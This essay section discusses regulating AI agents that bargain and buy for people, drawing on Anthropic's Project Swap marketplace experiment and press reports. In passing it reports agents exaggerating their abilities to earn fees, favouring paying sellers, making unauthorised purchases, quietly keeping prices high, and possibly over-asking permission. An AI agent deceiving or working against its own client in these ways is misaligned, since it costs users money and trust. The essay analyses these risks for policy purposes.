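American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that Anthropic's researchers compared automated agents to these professionals after Project Swap, the company's book market. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certificates, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

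Project Swap compared agents' rankings of books with their participants' own rankings. A regulator could use a similar test and require a minimum score before an agent spends someone's money. But a supplier could train its agent to rank books well even if it still chose flats poorly, so the test would have to resemble the task the agent will do.

A duty of loyalty would forbid a supplier to take a seller's money for recommending the seller's products, while a duty of disclosure would allow the payment as long as the user knew about it. Either duty is hard to enforce by examining single recommendations, since the supplier can nearly always give another reason for making them. An auditor would do better to copy the mock-shop experiment, varying the products at random and checking whether agents choose those of paying sellers more often. This audit would still miss agents that exaggerate their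 abilities in order to earn more fees, as the one in *The Confidence Game* did.

Loyalty can also conflict with cooperation. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half of the 201 participants' agents to be ruthless and the other half to try to get everyone a book they liked. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their own participants had ranked lower. A strict duty of loyalty might forbid that unless the client had agreed to it. Yet Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to a much stronger one gained six times as much.

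In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. Colliander's summary of the report describes several open questions, including how often an agent should check with its client and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic has also considered asking users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. The company declined to comment.

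A signed mandate could help settle who pays for mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether the participant in Project Deal had authorised his agent to buy a snowboard he already owned, and whether the user, the AI company or the organisation running the agent should bear such losses. If the AI company pays, it has a reason to prevent errors, but also to make its agents ask permission for everything. For someone who earns $30 an hour, ten two-minute check-ins would take $10 worth of time, which is a lot for a $12 purchase.

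Lawyers' rules would also permit a lot of hard bargaining. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly lie to the other side about an important fact, but statements about the price a client would accept usually don't count as important facts. An agent held to this standard couldn't invent a rival offer, but it could probably say that its client won't go above $80 when she would pay $100. If both sides' agents do this, they can miss a deal worth $40.

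### Should agents have to identify themselves?

A public register could link every agent to a person or company responsible for what it does. A job site needs to know whom an agent works for to limit each person to ten applications, and a seller needs to be able to trace an agent to recover a loss from it.

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. According to Smith's opinion, the string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon block Perplexity's agent. Sellers could charge identified agents different prices, too. Agents therefore have little reason to register unless they get something in return, such as the protected access Zhang and Xu propose. Without such a benefit, a register would mostly list the honest agents, while others kept posing as people using ordinary browsers.

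Registers can harm users too. If a register shows which agent each person uses, a seller can find the users of an agent with a known weakness and exploit them. A safer design would prove to the seller that an agent has a responsible owner and a valid certificate, but reveal the owner's identity only after a dispute.

### Public agents

Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large negotiation competition, thinks strong models could give bargaining skills to people who could never afford a representative. But she told the *Financial Times* that differences in bargaining power could grow if the best agents go mainly to the people with the most money. A government could respond by providing a good agent for free or subsidizing one.

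Whether free agents help people as a group depends on what the agents do. A free agent that compares prices can save its users money and make shops compete for everyone else. A free agent for a contest can reduce the contestants' combined gain. In the earlier $100 contest, giving the same agent to the rival who lacked one would close the gap between the two but cut their combined gain from $68 to $50, and taxpayers would also pay for the agent.

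Public agents may still be worth providing. Two people in a custody dispute should not face very unequal odds because one of them is poor, even if equal agents make the dispute longer. In the aid office example, though, subsidised help led the office to raise its requirements, and no applicant gained. So the case for public agents is strongest where they help people find or claim something without making it harder for others to get.

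The closest thing to a trial of a public agent is the free chatbot in the Dallas property tax experiment. It seems to have helped less educated owners less, so free access may not close the gap by itself. Someone also has to choose the public agent's aims. A tax office would have a reason to supply an overly cautious agent, because the agent would be helping people contest the office's own decisions. An independent body could run the service instead, as happens with legal aid in many countries. If most people used the same public agent, they would also be exposed to the same mistakes, which is an argument for vouchers that people can spend on different agents.

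### The case against intervention

Rules can protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose certification costs an agent's supplier $1 million a year. A supplier with 10 million users pays 10 cents for each of them, while one with 10,000 users pays $100. The small supplier closes, and the remaining ones face less competition for users. A platform that helped write the security standard could also drive out small suppliers by including requirements that security doesn't need.

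Early rules can also entrench one design. Smith's ruling depended on Comet's design, in which the agent runs in a browser on the user's own computer. An agent that visited Amazon directly from its supplier's servers might be treated differently, so suppliers now have a legal reason to prefer Comet's design even if the alternative would be safer or cheaper. Smith seems to have been aware of this danger, since he wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents and that the law would change with the technology.

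Some rules would stop agents from lowering prices. A ban on personal pricing would protect the customers who would otherwise pay the most. But it would also end discounts for students who can't afford the ordinary price, and stop shops from using personal prices to win each other's customers.

These objections are strongest against detailed rules on how agents must work. They are weaker against making suppliers pay for the harm their agents cause, because suppliers could still choose the design. When legislatures wait, they leave platforms to decide, through their terms of service, which agents people may use.

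### Causes that remain out of reach

None of these rules would stop separate pricing agents from keeping prices high by watching public prices. American competition law generally requires an agreement for a violation, and the agents can keep prices high without one. Expected damages restrained the sellers in Garra's simulations, but real sellers who have made no agreement can expect to pay no damages under current law. Changing the law would be difficult because a court would need to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate it for a simulated market, but in a real one they would have to separate the effect of overcharging from the effects of higher costs and better products.

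Rules can also do little about contests. Two rivals for a $100 prize would still spend $50 between them even if both had loyal, certified and registered agents. A limit on effort can save that money when someone runs the contest and can measure the effort, as a job site can count applications. But a client choosing between two builders can limit the length of their proposals, not how long their agents spend preparing them.

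Similar problems arise when each decision is lawful but the decisions together cause harm. Employers that buy the same popular screening software may each be choosing the most accurate tool available, and no single employer is responsible for an applicant whom they all reject. In bargaining, safe Pareto improvements (changes to the agents' instructions that are guaranteed to leave neither side worse off) could make clashes between tough agents less damaging, but only if each side could inspect the other's agent. A duty of loyalty or disclosure to one's own client would not give the other side that right.
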